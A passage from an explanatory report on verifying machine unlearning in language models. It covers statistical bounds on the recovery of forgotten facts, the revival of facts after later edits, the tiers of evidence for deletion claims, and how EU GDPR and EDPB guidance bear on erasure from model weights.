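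The facts in TOFU seem to be inferable, because its fictitious authors have predictable biographies. A reference model's loss on the forgotten answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for new questions that no model had seen. The screen rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, because its threshold required them to be more ignorant of the answers than even the reference model was. A verifier can check for this problem by giving the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt. If the base model then predicts the fact nearly as well as the trained model does, the fact is inferable and the screen should return no verdict.

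Yang and Yeung first set fixed limits on an unlearned model's damage to the kept facts and on lasting change after relearning. Even the reference model met all the requirements in only one of 45 cases. When they set the limits relative to the reference model instead, 38 unlearned models passed, across 15 cases. Most were from the Qwen family, where the tolerance was widest because repeated training of the reference model gave the most variable results. With the strictest tolerance, only four passed. A verifier without a reference model cannot use these relative limits.

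### A hypothetical audit of 50 facts

Suppose a verifier retrains an unlearned model on some of its forgotten facts and tests 50 others, with the controls that a relearning test needs. None of the 50 returns. This does not mean that the recovery rate is zero, because a low rate could produce the same result by luck. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which no recoveries in n independent trials would happen 5% of the time:

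(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, the bound is 5.8%, so the verifier could report that this retraining would probably recover at most about 6% of the forgotten facts.

The calculation assumes that each fact returns or stays hidden independently of the others. If the model retrieves all 50 through a shared pathway, as claim C implies, they will return together or not at all. The 50 failures to recover a fact then count as one observation, and the sample size is the number of independent attempts to reopen the pathway. The table shows how much this changes the bound.

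| How the facts behave | Independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 50 facts separately | 50 | 5.8% |
| Ten groups of five, each group together | 10 | 26% |
| All 50 together, five attempts | 5 | 45% |
| All 50 together, one attempt | 1 | 95% |

In the first row, the bound limits the share of facts that the retraining would recover, but with a single shared pathway, it limits the chance that another attempt of the same kind would recover all of them. The verifier would need about 50 independent attempts to bring that bound below 6%.

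A similar problem affects Yang and Yeung's own results. In 45 cases, one of their procedures for choosing among unlearned models never picked one produced by gradient ascent or NPO. If the cases are independent, the upper bound on how often it would pick one is 6.4%. But the 45 cases came from only nine models, each run five times, and runs of the same model may well behave alike. Counting each model once raises the bound to 28.3%. Yang and Yeung report both figures.

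If no facts return in an audit, the verifier cannot tell which row applies, because 50 separate failures look the same as one shared failure. The verifier needs other evidence, which could come from retraining a weakly unlearned version of the model and checking whether its facts return in groups.

The attempts must also be independent, so each should use a different random selection of facts for retraining and a different training order. Even then, all five could fail with every fact intact if each uses too few facts to undo enough of the shared update, as could happen in the toy memory. The bound therefore applies only to attempts of the same kind and strength.

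A verifier can estimate the test's sensitivity on a control model whose facts are known to be hidden. If the same retraining recovers 30 of 50 hidden facts in the control, the test detects about 60% of surviving facts. If it then recovers none of 50 independent facts in the audited model, the upper bound on the share that survives rises from 5.8% to 5.8%/0.6, or about 10%. This assumes that surviving facts in the audited model are as easy to recover as those in the control.

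### Revival after later edits

An audit applies only to the weights that the verifier tested, and developers continue to change their models. Earlier experiments showed that even rounding the weights or training on retained data can bring forgotten answers back. Carrying out a new deletion request may also bring them back.

Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested this on three small models by removing the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris, then the Colosseum's link to Rome, then a fact about insulin. He used AI Engram, a method that calculates which part of each weight matrix serves a concept and subtracts some of that part. He calculated each new edit on the already edited model. The table follows the Eiffel Tower fact in Qwen2 0.5B. The last column shows the average loss per answer token, converted to a typical probability.

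| Stage | Loss on the Eiffel Tower answer | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.05 | 95% |
| After removing the Eiffel Tower fact | 8.91 | 0.01% |
| After removing the Colosseum fact | 5.21 | 0.5% |
| After removing the insulin fact | 4.85 | 0.8% |

The two later edits made the right answer almost 60 times as probable, although neither was meant to affect it. In Qwen3 0.6B, the loss fell from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin edit. The third model, TinyLlama, showed little change, but it had barely learned the fact to begin with.

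The revival was partial, and the models would still rarely give the right answer. Schessl tracked only the probability of the correct answer, so some of the rise could come from a general disturbance that also made many wrong answers more likely. The loss of 13.20 is higher than random guessing over Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would give, so part of the later fall may only return the loss to that of a model that never learned the fact. The study also covers one set of six concepts, and its edits are calculated directly rather than made by fine-tuning.

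The order of the edits mattered as well. When Schessl removed the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts from Qwen3 0.6B, the loss on the untouched Colosseum fact was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other. A verifier therefore cannot test each deletion on a fresh copy of the model and assume the results will hold for the sequence. Schessl concludes that verification has to be repeated after every edit. The evidence is too limited to say how often forgotten facts will return in practice, but it is enough to justify treating an audit as valid only for the exact version of the weights that was tested.

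### What a developer can claim

Evidence for a deletion varies in strength, and each level supports a different claim. In the table, the second, third and fourth rows each add to the evidence in the row above.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails the phrasings used in unlearning | It no longer answers these questions | A paraphrase may bring the facts back |
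| On new paraphrases and indirect questions, it does no better than on comparable facts it never saw | These questions reveal no remaining knowledge | A block may hide the facts from every question tried |
| Patching finds no usable trace, and retraining recovers no held-out facts, although it does in a control model with hidden facts | The facts resist these recovery attempts, with a stated upper bound | The facts may be behind separate blocks or return under a stronger attack |
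| The model matches several reference models on all these tests | It behaves on these tests like a model that never learned the facts | The tests may miss a difference |
| The developer has retrained the model from scratch without the forget set | The documents in the forget set no longer influence the weights | Other documents may contain the same facts |

Without a reference model or full retraining, the strongest claim a developer can make is the one in the third row. The developer should report it with the model version, the date, the recovery attempts and the assumption behind the sample size. Calling the facts "erased" would overstate the result, because a model that blocks each fact separately could also pass every test in that row.

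Rejecting a claim of erasure takes much less evidence than confirming one. A few held-out facts that return under proper controls are enough, however well the model did on other tests. The developer could still claim that the model suppresses the answers, and suppression may be enough if users can reach the model only through a monitored service and nobody outside the company can retrain it.

### Erasure under EU data-protection law

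Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. There are five exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal claims. The article was not written with model weights in mind, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds little consensus on how to apply the right to language models.

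The closest official test comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) recognises that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the likelihood of someone extracting that data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

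This test is weaker than Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, under which the weights must reveal nothing about the fact. It is stricter than a test of the model's answers, because regulators also have to consider direct access to the model. The EDPB notes that measures aimed at outputs may make data harder to obtain through queries but not reduce the risk of extraction. A block near the output seems to have the same weakness, particularly if the model's weights are public and anyone can retrain it.

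An average recovery rate is also not enough, because the standard applies to each person. If a developer deletes the data of 1,000 people, an upper bound of 5.8% means that data about up to 58 of them could still be recovered. The EDPB adds that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested, and that claiming a model is anonymous does not by itself exempt it from the GDPR. Regulators should look for records of who tested the model, when and how. If they find the training unlawful, they can order remedies up to deleting the model.

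The EDPB opinion lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the extra safeguards a company can adopt, but it does not say whether fine-tuning-based unlearning satisfies an erasure request.

Two later documents strengthen the case for verification but do not settle that question. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) covers personal data in general and draws on replies from 764 organisations. It reports that many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it, and that partial masking does not meet the GDPR's requirements. For back-ups, it recommends that organisations check that data has been erased and be able to demonstrate it.

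In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, for data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identifying any individual in the dataset must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. Anonymous data can become personal again as techniques improve, so the EDPB recommends reassessing the risk periodically. The draft expressly gives no guidance on laws that require the original data to be erased. The law firm Hunton reports in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* that the public consultation runs until 30 October 2026, so the text may still change.
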